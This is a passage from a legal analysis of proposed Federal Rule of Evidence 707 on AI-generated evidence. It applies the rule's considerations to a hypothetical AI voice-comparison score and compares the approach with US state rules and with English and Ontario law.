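Capra had prepared three versions. One always required an expert to establish reliability. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made the rule almost identical to Rule 702. The committee preferred the middle version described above. Andrea Roth, the law professor who has advised the committee on machine evidence, noted that the draft uses the word "providing" for the expert requirement, which she took to allow a sworn statement instead of live testimony.

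A jury could therefore see the printout without a witness to question about it. In its note, the committee suggests that judges tell jurors that machine output can be wrong. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether the other side can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The other side usually cannot do this with a voice score. A general warning doesn't tell jurors about a specific error, such as someone leaving the operator's voice in the clip.

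For the same reason, prosecutors should almost never be able to use the exception for a voice comparison. Even an excellent published study cannot show that the caller's nine seconds of speech resemble the recordings in the study. Someone with relevant expertise has to make that judgment and answer questions about it.

### Applying the note's five considerations

The note to the revised draft lists five things that judges will usually consider. Applied to Brandt's printout, they would work as follows:

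1. **Whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represent the population in the case.** The developer should be able to say how many training speakers had the caller's accent and how many recordings came from mobile phones. If it cannot, the test on 100 men partly fills the gap, because it shows how well the trained system handles such voices.
2. **Whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances.** The same test meets this point if the caller spoke normally. If he shouted, the laboratory needs pairs in which one recording contains shouting.
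3. **What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.** A log should show whether the detective ran the comparison once or five times. If the vendor has since replaced the model and kept no copy, nobody can check whether the system would give 80 again.
4. **Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it.** A university's published test of the same version would count in the prosecution's favor. A license that forbids users to publish test results would count against it.
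5. **Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works.** The note compares this with what a human expert would have to disclose. Brandt's lawyer should receive an account of the training, the reasons for choosing the test speakers and the score for every pair. A product brochure would not be enough.

Brandt's prosecutors would also have to overcome the note's presumption against unexplainable processes, because nobody can say why two embeddings produced this particular score.

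The five considerations are useful, but they omit calibration. A system could meet all of them, rank voices well and still report a likelihood ratio of 8,000 where 80 would be right. The list is not exhaustive, so a judge can ask about calibration, and she should do so for any tool that reports a likelihood ratio. She should also ask who selected the nine seconds of speech, since that choice can change the result as much as the software can.

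### Disagreement between defenders and prosecutors

Even after the revisions, Elizabeth Shapiro said at the May 2026 meeting that the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. She argued that parties have rarely offered AI evidence without experts so far, and that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also objected that the definition of AI differs from the department's own, and that judicial notice is too subjective a way to exempt technologies that courts already trust.

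Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that defenders already see such evidence, and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to extract data from phones. She said an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns or relationships, she said, its output should have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements, and courts should be able to require an expert. The same distinction works well for audio, where copying a voicemail from Brandt's phone is extraction and scoring the voice on it is analysis.

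Prosecutors offer most of this evidence, and defenders have to respond to it. The defenders have the better argument. Rule 611 allows a judge to ask for an expert but does not require it, so whether a defendant gets a reliability hearing could depend on the judge. If the department is right that such evidence is rare, the proposed rule would add little work for prosecutors. The department's strongest point is that a vague definition would lead to hearings over tools that nobody doubts.

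### The decision not to proceed

The August 2025 draft could have taken effect on December 1, 2027, under a timetable from the Judicial Conference, the policymaking body of the federal courts. But the advisory committee decided on May 7, 2026, not to seek a second round of public comment on the revised text. Its parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), met on June 3 and 4 and reported only that the rule was under "continued consideration". Some accounts, including Proskauer's, attribute the decision to the June meeting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was by then more than three years from taking effect.

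The committee waited because members wanted technical experts to help define AI and wanted to know how parties could prove that an AI conclusion is reliable. They planned a meeting to hear from a panel of AI specialists and a panel of criminal and civil litigators, and to discuss Rule 707 together with draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. The meeting took place in Boston on October 15, 2026.

By early November, Law360 was reporting that officials were close to shelving the project. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the Boston meeting, already said the federal proposal had not survived public comment. Neither account amounts to a formal vote to abandon it. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

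Brandt's lawyer therefore has to work with the existing rules. Before trial, she should object that the printout is in substance expert testimony, no matter who reads it out, and ask for a hearing under Rule 702. She can also argue that the detective lacks the knowledge to explain the number, and that under Rule 403 the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the printout's value. If prosecutors offer a certificate under Rule 902(13), she should object to the printout's reliability as well as its authenticity. In *Weeden* and *Rios*, doubts about gunshot detection did not help the defendants, partly because their lawyers had not raised the right objection or asked for a hearing.

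### State rules

Bellin notes that states have not agreed on a solution either. Louisiana passed a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who should have known that a recording was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without saying so. This would help against a cloned voicemail, but not against the detective's printout, which did come from the program.

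A New York court went further in *Matter of Weber* (2024). An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a calculation of damages and could not say how Copilot worked. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should hold a Frye hearing on it. The ruling does not bind other New York judges. Its approach would cover the detective's printout because it depends on how the evidence was produced, regardless of who presents it.

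The California and Utah laws on AI-written police reports cover disclosure and record-keeping but set no test for admitting a voice score. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the gap in the federal rules often exists in state rules too.

### England and Canada

English courts admit expert evidence only if it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the practice directions for criminal cases, judges should consider the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and how the expert dealt with uncertainty. Brandt's examiner would therefore face much the same questions as under Rule 702. In *R v Slade* (2015), the Court of Appeal declined to admit new evidence from an automatic voice comparison system.

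English law favours the proponent more when output is offered without an expert. Courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. That presumption helped prosecutors convict hundreds of Post Office branch managers using evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting program. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It concerns whether the machine was working, not whether its method is valid, but a defendant who cannot inspect the software will struggle to challenge either.

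Ontario is preparing its own rules for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the draft would let a judge require a party offering evidence it acknowledges is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data and its inputs, and to support its validity and reliability. Judges would pay particular attention to unrepresentative samples and discriminatory bias. If a court found that a party had not disclosed that its material was AI-generated, the court would presume the material inadmissible. The committee that wrote the draft has sent it to the province's attorney general, and its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November 2026.

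The Ontario draft appears to apply whether or not an expert presents the evidence, which would avoid the American gap. It would not give the other side an automatic right to see prompts, the instructions that a user types into an AI system, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Lauwers told Wilbur that a party may keep its prompts private but risks having the evidence excluded. A judge could sensibly treat the settings of a voice system the same way, and not let an examiner report the ratio she got from one group of speakers if she will not say which groups she tried.
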